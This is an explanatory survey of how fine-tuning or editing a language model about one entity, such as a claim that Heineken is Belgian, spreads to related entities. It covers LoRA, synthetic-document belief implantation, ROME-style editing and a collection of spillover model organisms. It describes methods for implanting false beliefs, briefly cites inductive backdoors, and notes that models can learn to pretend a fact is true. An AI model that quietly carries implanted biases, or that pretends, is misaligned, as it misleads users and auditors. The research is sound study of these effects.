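# How fine-tuning a language model about one entity changes its treatment of related entities

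## What it means for training about one entity to spread to others

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The first stage of its training, called pre-training, uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The next stage, called post-training, uses a smaller, more selective set of texts to train the model to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a certain manner. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model.

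Some fine-tuning uses data about a single entity. A company might want its assistant to speak well of its products, and researchers sometimes teach a model a false claim about a brand or a country to see how readily it adopts the claim. The *target entity* is the person, company, country or place that the training data are about. A *neighbour* is an entity related to the target by category, geography, ownership, politics or frequent joint mention. For example, Carlsberg is a neighbour of Heineken, and the Netherlands is a more distant one. Training about a target often changes how a model treats neighbours that the training texts never mention. An auditor who sees only the finished model's behaviour therefore may not be able to tell whether the developer intended a bias toward one company or caused it accidentally by training the model about another.

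### How fine-tuning changes a model

What a model does with a prompt depends on its weights, the billions of numbers by which the program multiplies its input. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next in a training text. The gradient then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would make the actual token more probable, and one gradient step moves the weights a little that way. Fine-tuning repeats the step, often hundreds or thousands of times. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as

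$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the wanted answer and $y_t$ for its $t$-th token. The formula has no term for any prompt outside the training set. A change of weights that makes the wanted answers about Heineken more probable counts as an improvement, whatever it does to answers about Carlsberg.

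Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, and many of the experiments on spread use the cheaper method that Hu and colleagues introduced, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds on top. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

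The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Hu and colleagues cut the file that training produces from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is the same as the original before the first training step. After that, the correction applies to every input that passes through the matrix, and LoRA reserves no part of the adapter for the target entity.

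The two main forms of training data are supervised examples and synthetic documents. Supervised examples pair a prompt with the answer the model should give, and they can be very simple. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used sets of 98 and 99 examples, each pairing a question about the model's favourite sports team with a team's name. Synthetic documents are machine-written articles, reports and posts that all assume some claim is true. They don't demonstrate the wanted answer in a conversation, and the model trains on them as it did on web text in pre-training.

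*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes this second method, synthetic document fine-tuning, in detail. The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model next proposes types of document, comes up with specific documents of each type, writes them, then critiques and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at roughly $80 per claim with a small commercial model as the writer. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA. They also varied how many different prompts generated the documents while keeping the number of documents fixed. More diverse collections worked far better on questions about the claim's indirect consequences, but made little difference on direct questions about the claim. A developer's choice of documents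 can therefore change how far a claim spreads without changing the answers to direct questions about it.

The two forms are not sharply separate. Slocum and colleagues also tried invented conversations instead of documents, and these worked as well, provided the model trained on the user's turns and not only the assistant's. The method is also not limited to false claims. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the models' own specification, the text that sets out how a model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

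### Dispositions and how to measure them

A *disposition* toward an entity is a stable tendency in a model's answers about it, such as favouring it, distrusting it or asserting a given claim about it. The term is deliberately weaker than "belief". *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes language models as having a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs, so findings depend a good deal on the choice of measure. For example, Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

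The most exact measure is the forced-choice question, where the model must answer A or B and the researcher reads off the probability of each letter. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, describe incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and ask which country acted more justifiably. They express the preference in log-odds:

$$\log P(A) - \log P(B)$$

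Zero means indifference. A value of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the favoured country, and +3 about 20 to 1.

Answers to such questions can reflect more than preference. A model may favor whichever option comes first, so Bladon and Bent ask every question in both orders and average the results. It may also favor a name regardless of the question, so they also ask which country acted *less* justifiably, which should flip the answer if the preference is real. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed this test consistently enough for the main analysis. The measured preference also means little if the model was unlikely to answer with either letter. For one of their models, the two letters had a combined probability of 0.0004.

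Ratings are a similar measure. Terry asks the model to rate its support from 0 to 9 and uses the probabilities of the most likely digits instead of a single reply. Free-form answers are closer to what users see, but they have to be graded, now usually by another language model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that first decides whether an answer reveals anything about the trait in question and then scores it from 0 to 100. A second judge ranked a sample of the answers much as the first had (a correlation of 0.92), but the researchers compared the scores with human ratings only in spot checks.

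### Spillover, drift and reach

In an invented example, a developer tunes a model to praise one soft-drink maker. Testers ask the model the same questions about several companies before and after the tuning, and count the approving answers. Approval rises by 40 points for the soft-drink maker, by 15 for a rival that the training texts never mention, and by 5 for an unrelated steel firm.

The question about the rival is a *matched control*, a test identical to the one about the target except that it names another comparable entity. The question about the steel firm measures *drift*, the change that fine-tuning causes whatever its subject. For example, the training may have made the model more agreeable in general. If drift accounts for 5 points everywhere, then 10 of the rival's 15 points are *spillover*, a change in the treatment of an entity that the training did not mention, beyond what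 unrelated training would cause. Subtracting the same 5 points reduces the effect on the target to 35.

The weak point in this sum is the steel firm. It too is a company, and if the model has picked up a habit of praising companies, its 5 points are partly spillover and the subtraction takes off too much. A separate training run on unrelated material gives a cleaner estimate, but even then the kind of material matters. Hunter and colleagues, who study traits such as caring about the user instead of attitudes to entities, estimated drift in two ways for Qwen3.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies on data designed to bring out nothing in particular, and they also averaged the side effects of all the runs aimed at other traits. On their standardised scale, caring about the user fell by 0.34 under the neutral training and by 0.99 in the average of the other runs.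 Someone who subtracts the smaller figure will report a good deal more spillover than someone who subtracts the larger. (Hunter and colleagues themselves use "spillover" for the whole change, before any subtraction.)

For the soft-drink maker, that average would come from runs that train the model to praise a hospital chain, an airline and so on in the same style. Subtracting their average effect removes any general habit of praise and leaves only the effect specific to soft drinks, whereas subtracting the effect of a neutral run leaves the habit in. Either comparison can be right, but readers need to know which one a study used.

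Percentage points can also mislead, because a rise of five points near the top of a scale can be a larger shift than a rise of fifteen in the middle. If all three companies started at 50 per cent approval, the soft-drink maker gains 2.20 in log-odds, the rival 0.62 and the steel firm 0.20, the same order as before. But if the steel firm had started at 90 per cent and risen to 95, its gain would be 0.75, more than the rival's. Several of these studies work in log-odds for this reason.

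Across many neighbours, *reach* is how far from the target a trained disposition still appears, and *specificity*, a term from research on editing single facts in a model, is how much the change stays with its target. One small example of measuring reach is *Spillover model organism*, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which cds-jb trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48 synthetic documents asserting that Heineken is a Belgian beer. A model organism is a model deliberately given a known trait in order to study it, and the same account's collection, *Spillover Model Organisms*, holds 2,783 of them. On forced-choice questions, the trained model gave Belgium, the trained answer, an average probability of 0.58 for topics close to the brand and 0.09 for distant topics.

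Those two figures describe only the trained model, and one of the listed neighbours, Stella Artois, really is Belgian, so the original model would presumably answer "Belgium" there too. For the whole collection, cds-jb also publishes the difference between each trained model and the original, which is the better guide to spillover. The fading with distance also appears in subjects other than beer. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that ideological shifts from training on liberal or conservative conversations shrank as questions moved away from politics, though they still affected a later task on gender bias.

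### Inference, over-broad lesson or side effect

Even if the 10 points for the rival are real, they could have quite different causes, and only some of these would count as a fault.

The model may have drawn an inference that is correct given the new information, even if that information is false. If the training texts praise the soft-drink maker for meeting a strict new standard that applies to the whole industry, a sensible reader would think better of the rival too. *Believe It or Not* tests for this kind of spread. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues ask it about safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning the claim. This is a form of out-of-context generalization, in which a model acts on something that its training data imply but that is not stated in the data or the prompt.

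Too little spread can be as much of a defect as too much. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses a model's internal activity to estimate its credence in two kinds of statements: related ones that should become more credible after training, and unrelated ones that should not change. For example, training on a false claim about a new dwarf planet should raise the model's credence in a change to school science curricula, but should not affect its credence in a statement about how long sloths hold their breath. In the smaller of two Llama models, credence in the related statements shifted in the expected direction, but credence in the unrelated ones changed too. In the larger model, credence in the unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but for two of the three claims, credence in the related ones hardly changed either. With only 20 statements of each type per claim,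 this is weak evidence about the effect of model size, but it does show that a model can leave unrelated statements mostly unchanged without making the expected inferences about related ones.

With an over-broad lesson, by contrast, the training data fit both a narrow rule and a wide one, and the model learns the wide one. Documents that call Heineken Belgian are consistent with both "Heineken is Belgian" and "European lagers are Belgian", and the 48 documents may not rule out the second. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known example. Models trained to give old names for birds began to act in other respects as if they were living in the nineteenth century. The researchers offer an explanation but caution that explaining such a result afterwards is not the same as predicting it.

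The spread may also be a side effect of shared weights rather than of any lesson that could be put into words. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted single odd texts into a model's training. One of them linked joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. A rule about joy would not explain this; the word had become more probable wherever a colour was due. The effect was much weaker, but still present, on prompts about countries or jobs. The general idea is that a gradient step on one example changes the model's output on another in proportion to their similarity in what *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the model's gradient space. This is roughly how far training on each would change the same weights in the same direction, which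 can be a lot even when the examples are not logically related.

One result can fit several of these explanations. If the Heineken model calls Carlsberg Belgian, it may have learned too broad a lesson about lagers, or "Belgium" may have become a more likely answer to any question about origin, as "vermilion" did for questions about colours. The low figure for distant topics is some evidence against the second explanation, since "Belgium" was the trained answer there too. For the soft-drink maker, testers could rewrite the training texts so that the reasons for praise apply only to that company. If the rival still gained 10 points, correct inference would be a poor explanation. Testers could then ask about tea and bottled water to help judge how broadly the model had generalised, and ask for opinions of a film or a hotel to see whether words of praise had become more likely everywhere.

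## Changing one fact about one entity

Researchers first measured how a change to one entity spreads to others in work on *knowledge editing*, the practice of changing a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. Facts suit this kind of measurement because if an edit changes a tower's location from Seattle to Paris, anyone can work out which other answers should change and which should stay the same. This is much harder to work out for a preference, such as liking one brand of beer.

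Researchers represent a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit changes the object and keeps the subject and relation, $(s, r, o) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*)$. The subject is the target entity, here the Space Needle, and its neighbours include other buildings in Seattle.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which many later studies use for comparison. ROME is based on a finding about where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately.

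Meng and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 factual statements in three ways. First they ran it normally and recorded every internal vector. Then they added noise to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they kept the noise but restored a single vector from the normal run. When that vector was in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, restoring it recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks contributed far more to the recovery than attention did.

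The researchers concluded that these blocks work like a lookup table. A vector that represents the subject, the key $k$, goes in, and a weight matrix $W$ turns it into a value $v$ that carries what the model has memorised about the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris then takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The editor runs the model on the words "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, and averages the subject's vectors into $k_*$.
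2. **Find a new value.** The editor searches for a vector $v_*$ that, in place of the block's usual output, makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". The search also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. **Rewrite the weights.** The editor changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

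The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

Here $C$ summarises which keys occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such protection. ROME's protection is incomplete, however, and the formula shows why. For any other key $k$, the block's output changes by $\Lambda$ times a single number, so it moves along the same line as the target's. As a fraction of the target's own shift, the movement is

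$$\frac{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}$$

If the key for Seattle's Pike Place Market gave a fraction of 0.1, its value would move a tenth as far as the Space Needle's toward whatever encodes being in Paris. The model would still place the market in Seattle only if that movement were too small to change its answer.

### Whether similar entities keep their facts

To check this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. Each comes with questions about neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true. If the edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the neighbours are other subjects in Seattle. A neighbour passes if the model still gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris". The *neighbourhood score* is the share of neighbours that pass.

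GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, was already wrong about some neighbours before any edit, so it scored 83.0 per cent. After a ROME edit it scored 78.9 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the single false statement lowered the score to 10.3 per cent, because the model learned the new fact in every case but also applied it to nearly everything similar. A constrained version of fine-tuning, which limits how much any weight can change, kept the score at 78.6 per cent, but the model then favoured the new fact over the old one in only 48 per cent of rephrased questions, compared with 99 per cent for ROME.

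In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 XL is edited to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also said that another physicist, Robert Millikan, studied the biology of the mind. After an edit with MEND, which uses a second network to turn a gradient into a local weight change, it said Millikan worked in medicine. After an edit with ROME, it said he worked in astronomy, the same incorrect answer the unedited model had given.

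A loss of four points looks close to a solution, but the test names only the neighbour. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, looked at what happens when the prompt also mentions the target. They used ROME to tell a small GPT-2 model that the Louvre is in Rome. Once the prompt had mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Their stricter test, CounterFact+, therefore states the edit first and then asks about the neighbour, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, including MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads the change over several layers:

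| GPT-J | Neighbour alone | Edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The unedited model's score drops by 0.20 when the prompt contains a false sentence, so editing does not cause that part of the drop. Under the same conditions, ROME scores 0.30 lower than the unedited model, MEMIT 0.23 lower and constrained fine-tuning 0.09 lower. On the easier test, all three were within 0.04 of the unedited model, and MEMIT looked best.

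Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the edited and unedited models' probabilities for every possible next token, because the usual score covers only two words and would miss a rise in another, such as "Vatican". Both models receive the same prompt, so this comparison removes most of the prompt's own effect. Stating the edit in the prompt made the gap between the two models about five times as large for ROME on GPT-J and 1.6 times as large for constrained fine-tuning.

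Matched controls that name only the neighbour can understate spillover, because users may also name the target. Anyone who asks a model to compare two firms or two countries names both. Few users would recite a false fact before asking about something else, but in the Louvre example, mentioning the target was enough to cause spillover.

An edit can also damage facts that have no obvious connection to the one edited. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) reported severe effects on 16.51 per cent of unrelated facts under the best editor of the time. Facts that the model represents similarly to the edited one were affected first. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give an example in which editing a political fact disturbs an answer about music, and they propose a score for predicting which facts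 an edit will disturb.

The most systematic measurements of how far such effects spread come from unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) took 584 topics from a test of dangerous biological knowledge, ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic, and wrote about 353,000 questions at graded distances. They then measured the average loss of accuracy at each distance. For all eight unlearning methods they tried on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the loss was largest close to the target topic and shrank with distance, although for some methods it remained large even far away. This pattern differed between methods but hardly at all between four families of base model, so the reach of the damage seems to depend more on the unlearning method than on the base model.

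### Facts that ought to change too

A model can leave its answers about related entities unchanged and still have learned the new fact badly, because some of those answers should change. For example, a model that accepts that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also accept that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that follow from an edit its *ripple effect*. The paper illustrates the six criteria of its benchmark, RippleEdits, with an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

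| Criterion | Example | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings | Now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | Now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now include Carminowe |
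| Preservation | Prince's existing sister, Tyka Nelson | Still his sister |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Unchanged |

The criteria for what should stay the same cover only facts about Prince. RippleEdits leaves it to tests like CounterFact to check whether the model's answers about other musicians' families change, and it covers only facts within two steps of the edited one. Cohen and colleagues note that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but they do not test such distant pairs.

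The benchmark is built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It contains 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 false edits about random entities and 1,000 about popular ones, with roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. These add up to 4,000 edits, though the abstract gives a total of 5,000. The scores cover only edits that worked, and only questions whose relevant facts the model could already state correctly before the edit. A wrong answer therefore suggests that the change failed to spread or caused damage, rather than that the model lacked the facts beforehand.

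They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, though not every editor on every model. As a baseline, they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". They could also test this baseline on GPT-3, whose weights were not public.

Averaged over the criteria, the editors scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Stating the fact in the prompt scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA, and with GPT-3 it reached 78 to 90 per cent, depending on the subset. Scores on aliases were 87 per cent or more in every setting. Scores on logical generalization depended heavily on how well known the subject was. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 per cent for random entities and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit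 to a popular entity affects more facts, which leaves more room for error.

After ROME edited a fact in GPT-2 XL, the model got only 26.5 per cent of the edit's logical consequences right, averaged over the three subsets. It also retained only 37.6 per cent of the subject's other facts, such as the name of Prince's mother, even though the edit should not have changed them.

When a model fails to update an implied fact, it often does not give its old answer either. In a sample of 200 failures by LLaMA after ROME edits, the model gave its old answer in only about a fifth of cases. In 45 per cent it said something like "unknown", and in the rest it named a wrong object or produced unrelated text. When the new fact was in the prompt, 71 per cent of failures were of the "unknown" kind, which is a milder error.

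Putting the fact in the prompt only partly solves the problem. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that need a chain of two to four facts, such as the citizenship of a novel's author after an edit has changed the author. GPT-J answered 67.2 per cent of the questions correctly with the fact in the prompt and 18.1 per cent after editing with ROME. For Vicuna-7B, the figures were 20.6 and 12.2 per cent. Adding worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised the scores to 81.7 per cent on GPT-J and 87.3 per cent on Vicuna, so at least some of the prompt method's failures came from not working through the chain.

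### Wanted and unwanted ripples in newer models

These scores come from old models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even the original LLaMA from early 2023. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find the same two failures in newer open models with up to 70 billion weights. They do not cover the leading commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot edit.

The meaning of "ripple effect" has also shifted between papers, so a large ripple effect can be desirable in one and undesirable in another. Cohen and colleagues use the term for changes that should follow from an edit, Wang and colleagues only for damage, and Rinberg and colleagues for any unintended change in related knowledge. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates *positive ripples*, where implied facts change as they should, from *negative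 ripples*, where facts that should stay the same change anyway.

Across five editors tested on GPT-J, an average of 62.5 per cent of the implied facts took their new value (positive ripples), and 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong (negative ripples). Editors that spread a change further did not consistently do more harm. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, had the highest rate of positive ripples (68.2 per cent) and the lowest rate of negative ones (54.5 per cent). AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that protects a sample of other knowledge, came close to GLAME on positive ripples but had the highest rate of negative ones (71.2 per cent).

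Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) report the clearest results on a more recent model in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. They edited Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, using both realistic updates, such as a company's new chief executive, and implausible ones. The edited models gave the new fact 78 to 98 per cent of the time when asked directly. They correctly answered only 3 to 18 per cent of questions that depended on the new fact, like "Who is the wife of the UK Prime Minister?" after a change of prime minister. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from about 97 per cent to between 70 and 86 per cent.

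Those figures are for immediate answers. When the researchers told the model to reason step by step first, recall of the realistic updates fell from over 90 per cent to between 5 and 18 per cent. Whether an auditor finds the edit could therefore depend on whether the model reasons before it answers.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same editor on the same benchmark. *SUIT* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit scores 21 per cent on logical generalization for 100 edits of popular entities from RippleEdits. Huang and colleagues report about 60 per cent on three models. The set-up may explain much of the difference, because Huang and colleagues supplied every editor with related facts to edit along with the main one, which left fewer consequences to follow from the main edit alone.

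Another problem is that, because the original rule scores only successful edits, scores for different models and methods can describe quite different sets of facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed the check for success, depending on the model and method. The check can also be too lenient. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual evaluation with one closer to real use, under which ROME's success rate on CounterFact drops from 99.6 to 83.6 per cent and MEND's from 99.7 to 47.8 per cent.

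Editing methods still perform poorly on implied facts. Slocum and colleagues broke a detailed false story into single-sentence claims and inserted them into Llama 3.3 70B with AlphaEdit, but the model failed to apply the story to indirectly related questions. Prompting and synthetic documents both succeeded, at least for claims that were not absurd. When another model argued against a claim, the prompted model often abandoned it, while claims from synthetic documents mostly held up. RippleEdits does not test for this weakness in prompting.

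In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that implied facts change less reliably than the edited fact because ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. To test this, they trained a single mask, a pattern that sets chosen weights to zero, on thousands of edits. On GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10 per cent of the edited matrix made the model prefer the original answer again in 82 per cent of ROME edits that the mask had not been trained on. The figures for small Llama and Qwen models were 79 and 68 per cent.

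If one mask undoes edits about unrelated subjects, those edits must work similarly. According to Holmov and colleagues, the edited layer emits an unusually strong signal when the subject appears, and later layers attend to that signal at the expense of the old fact. The model still holds the old fact and can retrieve it when a question reaches it by another route. An overly strong signal would also fit the opposite failure, in which mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model give Rome as Obama's birthplace.

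Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target a particular layer, and its results on Qwen3-32B depended on how realistic the new facts were. Gao and colleagues trained the model on direct questions and answers about each new fact. After realistic updates, the model answered 86.5 per cent of the dependent questions correctly, far more than with any of the three editors. After implausible updates, it answered 23.7 per cent correctly, and its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell to 52.7 per cent, a larger drop than ROME caused.

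Their own method introduces each new fact through a short background story and trains the model on questions that require the fact as an intermediate step. Without step-by-step reasoning, the trained model correctly answered 93.8 per cent of questions that depended on the new fact when the update was realistic and 89.0 per cent when it was implausible. Its accuracy on neighbouring facts was 90 and 83 per cent respectively. Replacing the stories with bare statements lowered both recall and use of the new facts. The training answers came from a copy of the model that could see the new fact, and when that copy saw only a bare statement, it sometimes reasoned as if the user wanted it to pretend the fact was true. Training on such reasoning teaches a model to pretend too, instead of treating the fact as true.

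## Teaching a model that Monaco is in Spain or that IKEA is Finnish

Most editing benchmarks test whether a model's facts about related entities survive an edit, but not how the effect fades as those entities become less similar to the target. RippleBench measured this for knowledge that researchers were trying to remove. The nearest equivalent for newly taught claims is the 2026 collection that includes the Heineken model, cds-jb's *Spillover Model Organisms (2783 organisms, one repo)*. Each of its 2,783 models is a version of Qwen3-14B with one deliberate change. One was taught that the octopus is a mammal, another that Monaco is in Spain, and a third that IKEA is Finnish.

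### How the collection measures reach

Each model has a target, which cds-jb calls the trained anchor, and a trained answer. In *Spillover model organism — monaco_spain*, the target is Monaco and the trained answer is Spain. As with Heineken, cds-jb trained the model with a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 48 synthetic documents and nothing else.

Each model also has five classes of neighbours, ordered from nearest to farthest from the anchor. For Monaco, these are other European microstates (such as Andorra and San Marino), small or dependent territories (such as Gibraltar and Malta), the countries of Western Europe, the rest of Europe, and countries on other continents.

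The test for Monaco covers 327 held-out topics at varying distances. The model answers about eight forced-choice questions on each topic, and the topic's score is the average probability it gives to "Spain". A companion dataset holds a second score for each topic, which subtracts the original model's probability:

$$p_{\text{trained}} - p_{\text{original}}$$

If the probability of "Spain" for Andorra rose from 0.15 to 0.60, for example, the second score would be 0.45. A topic with a probability of 0.95 both before and after training would score zero.

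cds-jb built the collection in three waves, writing the first 50 specifications by hand, then generating 230 and later 2,503 more. There seems to be no paper behind it, and the protocol comes from the companion dataset's documentation. cds-jb reserves some of the adapters for testing tools that read an adapter's weights and describe what it learned, like those in *LoRAcles*.

### Seven claims about companies and places

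Each model has a page, called a card, that lists its design and results. The table shows figures from the Monaco card and six others: *nile_source_wrong*, *ikea_danish*, *nokia_swedish*, *ikea_finnish*, *ikea_italian* and *amazon_africa*. "Near" is the average probability of the trained answer for topics at an estimated distance of 0.3 or less from the anchor, and "far" is the average at 0.7 or more. The last column is the share of topics where the trained answer's probability was above 0.5.

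| Trained claim | Intended reach | Near | Far | All topics | Topics above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco is in Spain | medium | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 25% |
| The Nile originates in Ethiopia | medium | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 18% |
| IKEA is Danish | tight | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 28% |
| Nokia is Swedish | tight | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 39% |
| IKEA is Finnish | tight | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 15% |
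| IKEA is Italian | tight | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 25% |
| The Amazon is in Africa | tight | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 84% |

In all seven cases, the trained answer is less likely on topics far from the anchor than on topics near it, but the size of the drop varies widely. For Monaco, the probability of "Spain" falls almost to zero on distant topics. The model trained to put the Amazon in Africa still gives "Africa" an average probability of 0.69 on distant topics, which is higher than five of the other six models give their own trained answers on near topics.

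The designers' labels did not predict this. cds-jb marks each model's intended reach as "tight", "medium" or "leaky", and the two "medium" models in the table have lower far figures than all five "tight" ones. These seven models are a tiny part of the collection, so the labels may be more accurate overall. They are not very consistent, though. Two models learned that non-stick cookware is harmful to use, with almost the same anchor, but cds-jb labelled *non_stick_harmful* "tight" and *teflon_toxic* "leaky".

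### What the averages leave uncertain

The averages in the table don't subtract the original model's answers. This is a problem for several neighbours, as it was for Stella Artois with the Heineken model, because the taught answer is already true of them. Ericsson and Spotify, on the two nearest rungs of the Nokia ladder, are Swedish. The ladder for Danish IKEA includes Lego, Maersk and Novo Nordisk, which are Danish, and the one for Finnish IKEA includes Marimekko, which is Finnish. The Blue Nile does rise in Ethiopia.

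This problem affects the Monaco and Italian IKEA models least. None of the example places on the Monaco ladder is in Spain, and none of the 23 example companies on the Italian ladder is Italian. The full sets of topics are much larger, so they could still include a few Spanish places or Italian companies. Even so, the original model is unlikely to have given "Italy" an average near 0.59 for companies close to IKEA, so most of that figure is probably due to the training.

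The effect may not be a belief about those companies. "Italy" may have become a likelier answer to any question about origin, as "Belgium" may have in the Heineken model. The Amazon model looks like an extreme case. Its median score is 0.97, so it gave "Africa" almost all the probability on at least half of its 1,058 topics. Some of those topics are presumably places like Cairo and the Sahara, where "Africa" is correct. But the ladder also includes the Andes, the Danube and the Sydney Opera House, and a false belief about the location of one river should not change the model's answers about those.

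Two changes to the questions would help separate a blanket answer from a mistaken belief. Testers could ask which of two places is *not* in Africa, as Bladon and Bent did when they reversed their questions about countries. They could also leave the continent out of the options and ask about consequences of the claim, such as which language people speak along the river or which ocean it flows into.

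Distance is also an estimate, and the three IKEA ladders show how much it depends on the person or model that wrote the list. Wayfair and Crate & Barrel are on the nearest rung when the trained answer is Italy, because they sell furniture, but on the fourth of five when it is Finland, because they are not Scandinavian. Spotify is on the nearest rung for Denmark, because it is Swedish, and on the farthest for Italy, because it is in an unrelated industry. The near figures for Finnish and Italian IKEA therefore cover different companies, and any difference between them may partly reflect that.

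The collection's index measures reach by the average over all topics, which has a related weakness. The Nile model has higher near and far figures than the Monaco model, but a lower overall average (0.25 against 0.29). Either its topics are generally farther from the anchor, or its trained answer drops off sharply at middle distances. The average doesn't show which, so ranking the 2,783 models by reach would be unreliable without the scores for individual topics.

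The near figure may also understate how well the model learned the claim. The cards don't score the anchor separately, so the near average of 0.43 for Finnish IKEA could reflect a high score for IKEA and lower scores for its neighbours, or middling scores for both.

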